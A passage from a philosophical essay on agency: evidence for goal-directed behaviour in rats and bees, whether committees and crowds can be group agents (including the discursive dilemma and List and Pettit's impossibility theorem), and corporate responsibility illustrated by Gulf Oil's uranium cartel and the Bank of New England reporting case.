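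I think Vázquez-Millán and colleagues have the stronger argument. If habits formed within a day, it would be strange for so many to disappear once money was at stake, although people may also take more care to override a habit that costs them money. Either way, we learn more from a devaluation test when the animal stops than when it carries on. Stopping when the outcome loses its value is good evidence that the animal was acting for that outcome. If it carries on, we still need to know whether the outcome lost its value for that animal, and whether it had some other reason to continue.

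### Bees

Bumblebees recently did something that looks more like problem-solving than anything in the *Sphex* story. EARA's *bees solve complex problems using tools* describes a University of Oulu study in which bees could reach sugar in an artificial flower only by rolling a Styrofoam ball into place and climbing on it. Nobody had shown them that the ball could help. Some bees had previously explored only the flower, some only the ball, and some both. Only the bees that had explored both moved the ball to the right position, which suggests that they combined two separate experiences, as the rats did.

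Perhaps a bee just rolls the ball around and climbs up when it happens to end up under the flower. Raihani, in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, had a similar suspicion about the first experiment but found the follow-ups harder to explain that way. In one, the flower and the ball were on opposite sides of a barrier, and most bees fetched the ball and guided it through a small opening. In the other, each end of the enclosure had a barrier, with the flower behind only one. Bees rolling the ball at random should have taken it both ways, but the bees in the experiment overwhelmingly took it towards the flower.

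O'Brien's discussion of intentional agency starts with an imaginary bee that keeps trying to fly towards nectar no matter how much evidence it has that a barrier is in the way. The bee has no desire for nectar, because merely sensing nectar triggers its flight. The Oulu bees don't fit this description, because they went to get the ball, and a bee that could only head for the flower would not have done that.

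These experiments are good evidence that bees can meet the first criterion, since where they rolled the ball depended on where it would be useful. They are weaker evidence about the second. To test the second, we could let bees roll the ball for one sugar solution, make them averse to that solution while the ball is out of reach, and then give them back the ball with an empty flower. If the bees are goal-directed, they should be slower to roll it than bees made averse to a different solution.

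Researchers have also devalued sugar for honeybees. In *Toxic but Drank*, harnessed bees learned that an odour came with sugar. The experimenters then touched sugar to the bees' antennae and fed them an unpleasant substance, expecting the sugar, and therefore the odour, to lose its appeal. This could show whether a bee's response to an odour depends on how much it now values sugar. But unlike a rat pressing a lever, the bees didn't have to do anything to get the sugar, so the experiment can't show that they act because of what their actions will bring.

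There is also evidence that bumblebees flexibly trade off one motive against another. In *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2026) defend their earlier finding of such trade-offs against a critique, which had inferred from a misreported output that they used the wrong statistical model. They report that the corrected analysis strengthens the result. A trade-off test comes closer to showing weighing than a devaluation test does, because the bee has to respond to two motives at once. But single-celled organisms also balance conflicting needs, so a trade-off is better evidence of goal-directed action if the bee bases it on what it has learned about its options.

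In *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, Baran, Obidziński and Hohol propose describing insects with concepts that psychologists apply to human self-control, such as inhibiting an automatic response. A wasp that finally skips her visit to the burrow would fit that description, but she could also be following a routine in which a step drops out. Counting her visits will not tell us which explanation is correct. We would have to change what the visit achieves, for example by giving her a burrow whose whole chamber is visible from the entrance, and see whether she stopped going down sooner.

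## A crowd and a committee

A rat or a bee is obviously one thing, whatever we decide about its goals. In a group of people, each member is certainly an agent, but it is not obvious that the members ever make up a further agent. Ordinary speech doesn't help us decide, because we say that a crowd panicked as readily as we say that a committee rejected an applicant.

Some collections are easy to rule out as agents. List gives the example of the pedestrians on a street at this moment. Each is going somewhere, but supposing that they want something as a group would not help us explain anything they do.

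A bond market is a harder case, because it seems to hold information but is not directed at any outcome. Suppose a government announces a tax cut it can't pay for. Traders sell its bonds, its borrowing costs jump, and it withdraws the cut. Newspapers will say that the bond market wanted the cut withdrawn and got its way. The price of the bonds does reflect what thousands of traders know about the government's finances. But each trader sold because she expected the price to fall, and would have been just as happy to make money from a rise. If the government had kept the tax cut, the price would have settled at a lower level, and the market would not have tried some other way of getting rid of the cut.

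### Acting together

People can also act together, which pedestrians and bond traders don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* retells an example from John Searle. Some people sitting on the grass all run for shelter when it starts to rain. In a play, actors make exactly the same movements. Searle thinks the difference is that each actor intends that *we* do this, whereas each person caught in the rain intends only that *I* reach the shelter.

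Searle also held that someone could have such an intention even if the other people were a hallucination. This makes it hard to see how the intention could coordinate anybody. If no actor knew that the others had it, they would act together only by accident. Michael Bratman instead builds joint action out of several people's intentions and the connections between them. Roughly, you and I intend to wash the dishes together if each of us intends that we wash them, each intends this to happen because of both our intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between us. Our plans need not be identical. I may care only about the detergent and you only about the water temperature. But if we want different detergents and neither of us will give way, we don't yet share an intention.

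This still doesn't give us a group agent. Pettit imagines people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can save the child alone, but they all see that they could form a chain, so they form one and bring the child in together. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff edge, we could guess what such helpful people would think of, but the group has no organisation that would determine what it did. Pettit says the group lacks a plan for making plans. A club or a company has procedures for deciding what to do in situations its founders never considered, which Peter French called its internal decision structure.

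### Blaming a random collection

If the bathers had stood and watched, we would want to blame somebody. In a 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, Virginia Held argued that we can sometimes blame the collection. In one of her cases, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another, although together they could easily stop the attacker. What they should do is obvious, and Held thinks the collection is responsible for not doing it.

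In another case, a building collapses on a man, and he dies while three passers-by argue about how to free him. No single method was obviously right, so we can't blame them for failing to use a particular one. But Held thinks we can blame them for not forming a group that could choose a method.

This is puzzling if only agents can be responsible for what they do or fail to do, because the complaint is that there was no group agent. The collection had no way of deciding anything, so it couldn't have decided to organise itself. But any of the three people could have proposed a vote or offered to go along with somebody else's plan. We can therefore keep Held's verdict by reading it as a claim about what each of them should have done to help form a group. The blame is collective in the sense that none of them could have met the demand alone, but it doesn't require an agent besides the three people.

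### Strikers

List says the same about workers who go on strike. They coordinate, may share intentions, and bring about something none of them could alone, but the agents are still the individual workers.

Some philosophers think a strike shows that a company has goals of its own. They extend the account of minimal agency from bacteria to groups, and hold that a group is one individual if its activities keep one another going, as those of a plant's roots, stem and leaves do. A company needs customers, but they are no more part of it than the sun is part of the plant. Its employees are part of it, though they come and go as molecules do in a body. If the company's goals were simply those of its members, they argue, most members would never walk out. This doesn't follow, because the goals that most workers reject might be those of the managers or the shareholders rather than of the company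 itself.

The same idea is more useful when applied to the strikers. Suppose the workers at one factory walk out after an accident, with nobody in charge. The walkout lasts as long as enough of them individually want to stay out, and List's description fits it well. Now suppose a union runs the strike. Members' dues pay for organisers, the organisers hold ballots and hand out strike pay, and the strike pay keeps members in the union. If the company brings in replacements through a back gate, the union moves its pickets. If the company makes a partial offer, the union can accept it, reject it or ask for more. It is natural to call the union an agent and the strike something it does.

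The union's decision procedures matter more here than the fact that its activities sustain one another. A bond market also sustains itself, since traders come to find other traders and their presence makes trading easier for those who come next. Defenders of the extended account can reply, correctly, that being one individual is only one of several conditions of agency. But then the account of individuality doesn't tell us which self-sustaining groups are agents.

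A group with procedures also needs people to follow them. Pettit contrasts a company with an ant colony, which pursues recognisable goals although no ant has any say in what it does. People have to go along with a group intentionally, at least in the sense of knowing that they are contributing to what it does. When enough of a company's workers stop going along, there is a strike. They need not go along willingly, since a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still plays her part in the company.

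### An admissions committee

A committee appears to have an easy way of deciding what it thinks, because its members can vote. Deborah Tollefsen uses the example of a college admissions committee with three members. Suppose its rules tell it to admit a candidate if, and only if, her grades, test scores, essay and references are all good enough. Ann, Ben and Carla read the file and come to these views:

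| | Grades | Test scores | Essay | References | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody has made a mistake in reasoning. Each member thinks the candidate falls short on one criterion and that the committee should therefore turn her down. But for each criterion, a majority thinks she meets it. If the committee adopts the majority view on everything, it will hold that she meets every requirement for admission, that anyone who meets them should get in, and that she should not get in.

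Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges may find that there was a contract, and a different two that he broke it, while only one finds both. The same thing can happen to any group that takes a view on connected questions, even if it takes them up months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. Those votes then limit what it can consistently say about the rest of its budget.

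### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps majority voting is to blame, and a cleverer rule would do better. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of a short list of apparently modest conditions. There are three conditions on the rule:

- It must work whatever views the members hold, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.
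- It must not matter which member holds which view.
- It must treat every proposition alike. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or reject both.

The group's own views must also be complete and consistent, and they must include everything that follows from them. They are complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.

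A simple case shows why these conditions conflict. Suppose the committee has only two criteria, grades and essay, and considers three claims: that the grades are good enough, that the essay is good enough, and that they are not both good enough. Ann thinks both are good enough, Ben thinks only the grades are, and Carla thinks only the essay is. So Ann and Ben accept the first claim, Ann and Carla accept the second, and Ben and Carla accept the third.

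Each claim therefore has two supporters. Since it doesn't matter who the supporters are, and the rule treats all claims alike, the committee must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it rejects the claim that the grades and essay are not both good enough, so it must accept that both are. But it has also rejected the claim that the grades are good enough, so it contradicts itself again. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires unanimity or one that lets the minority win. We can construct similar patterns for any other number of members.

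### Ways out

A group that wants coherent views has to give up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit go through the options.

The members might talk until their views are less scattered. They don't have to agree, as long as we can line them up from left to right so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views are the same as hers and just as consistent. But a committee can't count on its members lining up like this.

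The group might instead let one member decide. This guarantees consistency, but it makes the group rather like the hollow robot with a hidden operator. Pettit concedes that we might describe such a group as one person, the dictator, getting others to pursue his goals.

The group could also accept only what a large enough majority supports. With *k* propositions to vote on, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees consistency. The admissions committee votes on five propositions (the four criteria and the decision itself), so each would need more than four-fifths of the three votes, which means all of them. The committee would conclude that the references are good and that the candidate should not get in, and would have no view on anything else. A group that needed this much agreement would often be unable to act.

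The option closest to what committees actually do is to vote only on the criteria and derive the decision from the results. This restores consistency by giving up the requirement to treat every proposition alike. The committee finds that the candidate meets all four criteria and admits her, even though every member thought it should reject her.

If the members vote only on whether to admit the candidate, they reject her unanimously. But if she asks which criterion she failed, the committee has no good answer, since a majority thinks she met each one. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, reports that Tollefsen recommends voting on the criteria instead because it preserves the group's rationality.

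Szigeti also lists drawbacks of this procedure. The choice of which propositions to treat as premises is often arbitrary. For example, one member may find it obvious that the candidate isn't ready for college and conclude that something in her file must be weaker than it looks. The procedure also invites manipulation. If Ann foresees the result, she can vote against the test scores as well as the grades. The test scores then fail two to one, and all three members get the rejection they wanted. But the committee's official view is then that the candidate's test scores were too low, which only Ben believes.

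Voting on the criteria is usually more accurate than voting directly on admission, but not always. Suppose each member judges each criterion correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority then judges each criterion correctly about 90 per cent of the time. If a candidate meets all four criteria, voting on the criteria admits her about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for voting on admission. If she fails exactly one, it wrongly admits her about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent. A college should therefore vote on the criteria if its main concern is to avoid turning away good students, but it might do better to vote on admission if it is more concerned about admitting weak ones.

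Pettit suggests a more flexible method, the straw vote. Members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against what the group has already decided. If there is a conflict, they discuss whether to give up the new vote or an earlier one, with no formula for choosing. Pettit concludes that a group like this has to make up its own mind, because what it thinks on a given question may not be what most of its members think.

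A group agent can begin with a joint action by people who don't yet form one. The committee's members can act together in the way the bathers did when they formed a chain. Each member sees that their votes conflict and wants the committee to be able to act, so together they set up a way of resolving conflicts.

### What the dilemma proves

Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma, and *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes it as central to List and Pettit's case that groups are autonomous from their members. Tollefsen concludes from it that groups are "literally intentional agents". The table alone does not support that conclusion. A polling company could put the same questions to three strangers in different cities and get the same pattern of answers. The majority views would be just as inconsistent, and the company could remove the inconsistency by ignoring the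 last column, but the three strangers would still not be an agent. The committee differs because it acts on its views and has some way of repairing them when they conflict.

Szigeti accepts that groups can have views that none of their members hold, and that those views can be irrational even when every member is rational. But he denies that groups reason. When a committee contradicts itself, individual members have failed to think about how their votes would combine, and any blame is theirs. Any reason for the committee to change its view is a reason for its members to do something about it.

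Szigeti is probably right that Ann, Ben and Carla do all the reasoning in the room. But this counts against group agency only if an agent must reason without help from other agents. List's three conditions allow a committee's beliefs and goals to depend on what three people are thinking.

### Can we explain committees without group agents?

List thinks we should believe in group agents for much the same reason that we believe in gravity. His argument has two premises:

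1. We can't make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for believing that it has that property.

So we are provisionally justified in believing that those groups are intentional agents. To support the first premise, List points out that economists model firms as rational agents pursuing profit, and international relations scholars model the Cold War as a game between two players. He thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. The argument doesn't extend to pedestrians, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

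The second premise needs the word "provisional". Some economic models describe a whole country's spending as the choices of a single representative consumer. Even an economist who couldn't do without this device wouldn't conclude that this consumer exists. List can reply that we have special reasons not to take the representative consumer literally, since its inventors meant it as a simplification. But people who doubt that groups are agents think they also have special reasons not to take group agency literally.

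The first premise is more plausible for some committees than for others. Suppose the admissions committee only applies its four criteria. If Ann retires and Dev replaces her, the committee will keep rejecting candidates with poor essays, and an explanation that mentioned only Ann's votes would miss this. But a single rule covers everything the committee does, so by Bennett's unity condition we have little more reason to attribute goals to it than to the thermostat.

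Now suppose the committee is trying to fill a hundred places with students who will graduate. One spring too few candidates accept their offers, so it turns to the waiting list. The next year it finds that test scores don't predict who graduates, so it stops requiring them and starts interviewing. This committee has a much better claim to be an agent, because its changes make sense once we know what it wants and what it has learned, even though no single rule connects them. They would still make sense if three different people had made them.

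### Ludwig's individualism

Kirk Ludwig argues that we can accept everything we ordinarily say about what groups do without believing in group agents. He starts with sentences such as "We built a boat", which can mean two things. It may mean that each of us built a boat of our own:

For each one of us, there is an event of building a boat of which that person is the only agent.

Or it may mean that we built one together:

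There is an event of building a boat of which each of us is an agent, and nobody else is.

Both readings mention only individual people and events, even the second, which describes a single event with several agents. Ludwig's account, which builds on Davidson's treatment of actions as events, fits the bathers very well. Each of them helped to bring the child in, and we don't need to count the chain as an extra rescuer.

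Committees are harder for Ludwig to explain, because a committee can act when most of its members do nothing. If the secretary posts the letter of admission, the college has admitted the candidate. Ludwig explains this through proxy agency. The members have accepted a system of roles in which the secretary's actions, within limits, count as the committee's.

This makes his view much stronger than the simple idea that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Margaret Gilbert's counterexample to that idea. A company sets up two committees with the same members, one to write a dress code and the other to assess the new phones. All the members think that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all of them know that the others think so. The dress-code committee may well hold that spandex is unsuitable, but the phone committee has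 no view on it. Ludwig can explain this without adding two extra minds, because the same people have accepted different roles.

Frederick Stoutland takes the opposite side in *The Ontology of Social Agency* (2008). He agrees that acting usually requires somebody to move her body, but denies that actions consist of bodily movements. If he is right, a committee's lack of a body of its own doesn't stop it from being an agent. Davidson, who thought that all we ever do is move our bodies, would have found this much harder to accept.

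Committees could still be agents even if Ludwig can translate every sentence about them into sentences about their members. The translation could miss a pattern, as Dennett's Martians did with the stockbroker. When the committee dropped its test-score requirement, Ann voted for the change because she had read a report, Ben because he trusted Ann, and Carla because she wanted to go home. These facts explain the vote, but they don't show what it had in common with the interviews and the waiting list.

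The comparison with the Martians is imperfect because committee members want things, unlike the particles the Martians track. Sometimes what members want explains a group's behaviour better than any goal of the group. If the committee keeps admitting Ben's relatives, for example, we should explain its decisions by what Ben wants rather than by what the committee is trying to achieve.

### Useful fictions

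Lars Moen defends a different kind of scepticism in *Groups as fictional agents*. A fictionalist can agree that it is useful to talk as if groups had beliefs and goals, but denies that they really have them. On this view, a newspaper report that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low is useful but, strictly speaking, false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers three replies. We hold companies responsible for their actions, and we couldn't do so unless they literally had intentions. Talk of group attitudes also explains and predicts what groups do, which is some evidence that it is true. If such talk were false, journalists, lawyers and social scientists would be spreading falsehoods all the time.

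The appeal to responsibility has the argument backwards, since our practice of blaming companies may itself be a mistake. The last reply is not much better, because people can say that the sun has gone down without anyone taking it as a false claim about astronomy. The appeal to explanation is more serious, though the Encyclopedia itself acknowledges that false theories can sometimes explain things well.

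Strategic voting helps the fictionalist. When Ann votes against test scores that she thinks are fine, the committee ends up with a consistent set of views, but only because Ann wanted a certain result and worked out how to get it. If consistency always came about this way, we could explain it by what the members wanted and how they expected one another to vote, without supposing that the committee cared about its own consistency.

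But we should ask what would happen if Ann left. If the committee then went on contradicting itself, its apparent rationality was Ann's. The explanation doesn't depend on her if the straw-vote procedure, the minutes and the members' habit of checking them would still have brought the committee's views into line. Fictionalists might answer that the new members would have their own reasons for following the procedure. They would, but we can predict what the committee will do without knowing those reasons. For groups like this, calling the group's goal a fiction seems to add only a reluctance to use the word "goal" for something without a brain.

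### Speaking for itself

So far we have treated a committee much like a robot or a rat, by watching what it does and asking whether a goal and some information would explain it. Pettit thinks this misses how we usually recognise group agents. He distinguishes persons, who can tell us what they think and expect us to rely on their word, from agents such as dogs, whose behaviour we can only interpret. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, he argues that groups that hold themselves to standards of reason as a group are personal as well as intentional subjects.

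Pettit's account of what persons can do begins with excuses. Suppose I tell you that I intend to come to your party, and then I don't come. If I was reporting on my state of mind, as I might report on someone else's, I have two excuses. I can say that I was wrong about what I intended, or that I changed my mind. If I *avow* the intention, in his terms, I give up the first excuse. If I *pledge* it, I give up both. You then have more reason to rely on my words, because I have more to lose if I don't live up to them.

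Groups can avow attitudes too, and Pettit thinks they do so automatically. When the admissions committee announces through its proper procedures that it intends to interview every applicant, the announcement gives it that intention, provided the members go along with it. So it can't later say that it misread its own intention. If it also guarantees every applicant an interview, it gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. It couldn't pledge in the same way to go on believing that test scores are useless, since new evidence might show that they are not.

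This fits how we deal with committees. A rejected candidate writes to ask why the committee turned her down, without first studying its behaviour to find out whether it has beliefs. If it told another applicant something different, she complains. She treats the committee as something that owes her an explanation and can give one.

Some philosophers think a group needs more than a good procedure for combining votes to be able to answer her. Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* describes Carol Rovane's view that a group agent needs its own point of view from which to deliberate and criticise itself. Rovane argues that it makes sense to ask a group why it did something only if it has such a point of view, and that List and Pettit's account can't support this. The objection works against a committee that only counts votes on four criteria. It is weaker against Pettit's straw vote, because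 members who have to decide which earlier judgement to give up are already criticising the committee's views from the committee's position.

Engaging with a group is still an imperfect way to find out whether it is an agent. Any bather could have stood up and announced, "We, the people of this beach, intend to keep children safe," and might have given a journalist sensible and consistent answers. But nobody had agreed to act on what he said, so his announcement would have made no difference the next time a child was in trouble. Conversely, a union that refuses to answer letters can still be an agent. Talking to a group shows that someone speaks for it, but we still need to find out whether its members act on what that person says.

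## A corporation that joins a cartel and a bank that should have known

The three members of an admissions committee can talk to one another. A large company has thousands of employees, most of whom never meet and few of whom have any say in its decisions. If such a company is an agent, it must be able to intend and know things as a company, and it is not obvious how it could do either.

In 1979 Peter French argued that companies have intentions of their own. His main example was Gulf Oil, an American company that joined an international cartel of uranium producers. A newspaper report, *Top U.S. court refuses to halt anti-trust suit*, says the cartel controlled prices and supply between 1972 and 1975, and that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large buyer of uranium, sued the cartel's members for price-fixing. Gulf protested that the Canadian government had forced it to join. According to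 Time's *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout*, whether Gulf had joined willingly was one of two important questions the lawsuits raised. Everybody involved seems to have assumed that a company can act willingly or unwillingly, and French tried to explain how.

### Three votes and one decision

French imagines three executives deciding whether Gulf will join the cartel. They read reports, legal opinions and financial forecasts from lower down the company, then vote. Why does this count as Gulf joining the cartel, and not just as three people voting?

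His answer is that every company has an internal decision structure. The lecture slides *Corporate Moral Agency* describe it as a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom, together with a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as which committee must approve a large contract. Others concern policy and require a decision to fit the company's general beliefs about how it does business. French compares the chart to the list of pieces in chess, and the rules to the rules for moving them. Pushing a piece of wood diagonally counts as a bishop's move only because of those rules.

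We can therefore describe the same event as three executives voting or as Gulf joining a cartel. French thinks that if the decision carries out established company policy, we can properly say that a corporate desire and a corporate belief caused it. Gulf wanted to profit from uranium and believed that the cartel would raise the price. The executives may have had different reasons. One may have wanted to please the chairman, and another may have thought the cartel was a mistake but not wanted to lose the vote.

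French borrowed this move from Davidson, who held that when a woman flips a switch and alerts a prowler, she performs one action under two descriptions. Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, objects that Davidson was writing only about human beings, but that matters little, since an idea can apply to cases its inventor never considered. A bigger problem is that the woman is the agent under every description, whereas French needs a second agent, and redescribing an event can't add one. We could describe her flipping the switch as the electricity company making a sale, but that wouldn't mean the company turned on the light.

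So the company's reasons have to affect its decision. French requires only that the vote be consistent with company policy, which is not enough. Larry's trip to the barber was consistent with his desire for cream soda, but that wasn't why he went. Suppose a rival producer had bribed all three executives, and none of them had read the reports. Joining the cartel would still have fitted Gulf's policy of making money, but Gulf would not have joined in order to make money. To show that it did, we would need evidence that the executives would have voted differently if the reports had predicted a loss. This will often be true in a well-run company, and the minutes may help us find out. If it is true, French's conclusion holds because the company's structure shaped the decision, rather than because the structure lets us redescribe it.

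### Could a company break the law?

John Danley's reply to French, subtitled "The Case for Anthropological Bigotry", argues that only beings with certain physical and mental properties can be morally responsible. A second set of slides, also called *Corporate Moral Agency*, summarises his objections. One is that a company's official structure does not reflect how its people really make decisions. If we redrew it to match what they do, it would no longer give us a standard for telling the company's acts from acts that employees merely perform at work.

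Danley's objection about the charter is sharper. A company's charter, its founding document, typically authorises only lawful business. If the charter helps to define which acts are the company's, an illegal act can't be one of them. The executives who voted for an illegal cartel would then have acted outside the structure, and Gulf itself would never have joined. The comparison with chess strengthens the objection to French, because sliding a bishop along a row doesn't count as a move, even a bad one.

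French needs to separate the rules that identify a company's decisions from the rules that those decisions ought to follow. Suppose a tennis club's constitution forbids gambling, and the members vote at a properly called meeting to run a lottery. The vote broke the club's rules, but the club still ran the lottery. In the same way, Gulf's procedures could make the vote Gulf's decision even if its charter forbade the action chosen. French would have to give up the idea that a company's own decisions must fit all of its policies, but this is a small concession because people also act against their own principles.

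Danley also accuses French of changing the meaning of "intend" while claiming to use it in the ordinary way. He argues that, in French's sense, we could say that plants, animals and machines have intentions, including a chess computer. This objection is weaker than it looks, because some animals clearly do have intentions, and a chess program that chooses moves by comparing the positions they lead to is at least a candidate. The conclusion seems absurd mainly because French went on to call companies "full-fledged moral persons", and having intentions is not enough to make something a moral person.

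Thomas Donaldson made much the same point against French. Axeman reports that Donaldson set two further conditions for a company to be a moral agent. It must be able to use moral reasons in its decisions, and its decision process must be able to control its policies and rules as well as its individual acts. Gulf's vote might show that Gulf acted intentionally without showing that it met either condition.

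Danley suggests that a company is like a machine that a few people control for their own benefit, and that we should direct our concern at its designers and operators. This fits a shell company that one man uses to hide his money. It fits Gulf less well, because a large company also selects its operators. It may soon replace an executive who keeps voting against profitable deals.

### Whose hands?

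Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. In his view, responsibility requires an intention and an act that both originate in the same agent. The agent forms a plan in his mind and carries it out by moving a body that he directly controls. A company has no body, so only its members can carry out a plan. Even if Gulf had an intention, the movements that carried it out would be those of its members. Velasquez adds that people make company policies, and that these policies take effect only when other people freely choose to follow them.

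He thinks that when we blame a company, we are really blaming some of its members without knowing which. He thinks talking this way is dangerous because the people who did wrong may escape punishment.

The main difficulty in holding a company responsible is that it always acts on its intentions through somebody who could have refused, not that it lacks a body. Velasquez's later work helps to show this. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) reject attempts to defend the responsibility of robots by comparing them with companies. They point out that companies, unlike robots, are made up of agents and act through them, so it may be easier to argue for a robot's responsibility directly.

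How much this matters depends on what a refusal would change. If a clerk at Gulf refuses to post the signed agreement, her manager will ask another clerk. She controls whether she posts it, but not whether Gulf joins the cartel. The executives have far more control. If the three of them could direct Gulf however they liked, regardless of its policies and reports, then Velasquez would be right to focus on them rather than the company.

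Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, grants that groups can be agents but denies that a large company is one. He imagines three pirates who seize a ship and turn it south while the captive crew scrub the deck. It would be wrong to say that everyone on board turned the ship, because only the pirates did. He applies the same reasoning to Volkswagen, whose managers and engineers fitted diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests. The workers who installed windshields knew nothing about the scheme and took no part in it, so if "Volkswagen" includes them, he argues, Volkswagen did not cheat. If the name means only the managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them.

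Strudler also argues against relying on the chart. He draws up a decision structure for an organisation made up of himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that lets him commit crimes. Then he paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The three of them obviously did not do it together, because a chart matters only if the people named on it act on it.

The pirate argument is less convincing. An agent can act without all its parts joining in. The woman's liver played no part when she turned on the light with her hand, but we still say that she turned it on. Strudler could reply that a windshield fitter, unlike a liver, may lose her job if a court fines the company. That is a good reason to be careful about punishing companies, but it doesn't show that Volkswagen didn't act. Blaming the company also isn't always redundant. Suppose Volkswagen had replaced every manager involved, and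 the new ones, facing the same targets and the same pressure to hide bad results, had started cheating again. An explanation that mentioned only the first managers would have left out the targets and pressure that remained after they were gone.

### Plans and norms

French later changed his account in ways that help with some of these objections. A chapter of his 1984 book uses the crash of an Air New Zealand plane on Mount Erebus in Antarctica to discuss what he called the principle of responsive adjustment. Under this principle, we expect anyone who has caused harm, even unintentionally, to change so that it doesn't happen again. If they don't, we can hold them responsible for the original harm too. An airline can meet this expectation by rewriting its procedures. Whether it does so is better evidence of whether it is an agent than a single vote is, and it bears directly on Donaldson's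 second condition.

In 1979 French talked about corporate desires, but by 1996, in a passage that Strudler quotes, he was describing a company's acts as advancing corporate plans. Plans are much easier to find in a company than desires. A plan to open a mine in three years appears in budgets and contracts, rules out other uses of the money, and gives employees a reason to hire geologists now. Human plans work in much the same way, so Danley would find it harder to argue that "plan" changes its meaning when applied to a company.

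Pauer-Studer thinks that all such accounts leave out what makes a group an agent. A decision procedure, such as the committee's rules for combining votes, is only a means to the group's ends, so there must already be an agent to judge whether the procedure is a good one. She thinks a set of norms constitutes that agent. The group's constitution makes it a company, a church or a trade union, and so gives it standards for judging whether its actions make sense. Suppose a company says it respects workers' rights and then moves its factories to countries where workers have little protection. According to Pauer-Studer, this undermines the company's coherence as well as its reputation.

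She takes the term "constitutive standard" from Christine Korsgaard, who explains it with a house. Something without walls or a roof is not a house, but a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. This is a better answer to Danley than French gave. Gulf's charter can be part of what makes Gulf the company it is, even though Gulf can fall short of it by joining an illegal cartel.

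It is less clear that norms must come before procedures. A company's founders can choose its first procedure, and the company can use that procedure to choose the next. The norms also don't need to be moral. Pauer-Studer accepts that exploiting badly protected workers would make sense for a firm committed to ruthless profit. John Ladd went further, arguing that a business organisation can count something as a reason only if it serves the organisation's goals, so moral principles can't enter its decisions. This seems too strong, since the people who set a company's goals can make obeying the law one of them. But a company could have norms in Pauer-Studer's sense, and be an agent because of them, without being much of a moral agent.

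### Thirty-one withdrawals

In the Gulf case, the executives knew what they were voting on. Companies can also do wrong because what their employees know never reaches the people who should act on it.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the appeals judge Bownes describes 31 cash withdrawals that a customer, James McDonough, made at the same branch between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received the total, always more than $10,000, in one lump sum. American banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government within fifteen days, but the bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena.

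Failing to report was a crime only if the bank did it willfully, which meant it had to know about the requirement. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew if any employee knew, in the course of his work, that several checks could require a report. The judge said they also had to look at the bank as an institution, whose knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew all of it.

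The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications, but the appeals court disagreed. Bownes wrote that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and that a company knows the total of the pieces. It made no difference whether the employees handling one part of an operation knew what the others were doing.

The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The evidence of the bank's knowledge did not depend on combining what different employees knew. Branch managers and head tellers had received a memo with instructions to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report one because he was "a good customer". Other employees suspected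 that he was a bookmaker.

The jury nevertheless acquitted Murphy and another head teller of helping the bank to break the law, and acquitted McDonough too, which left the bank as the only guilty party. Pettit has argued that we should hold companies responsible partly because there may otherwise be a shortfall, in which something bad happens and nobody answers for it. Bhargava and Velasquez rightly reply that a bad event doesn't come with a fixed amount of responsibility that someone must bear. If the bank was guilty, it must be because of something about the bank, not because the jury acquitted everyone else.

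### Can a bank know what nobody in it knows?

Suppose the evidence had been weaker. A teller knows how much cash McDonough takes away but thinks each check counts separately. A lawyer at head office knows the checks count together but has never heard of McDonough. Nobody knows that the bank has a withdrawal to report. Under the trial judge's instruction, the bank still has the knowledge the offense requires.

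People sometimes fail to connect things they know. I may know that Monday is a public holiday and that the library closes on public holidays, and still walk to the library on Monday. It would be natural to say that I should have known it was closed, because I had both pieces of information and a moment's thought would have connected them. Whether the bank is in a similar position depends on how easily the teller's information could reach the lawyer, or the reverse. If tellers regularly phone head office about large withdrawals, a call might be the bank's equivalent of a moment's thought. Without such a practice, it is hard to see in what sense the bank has both pieces of information at all.

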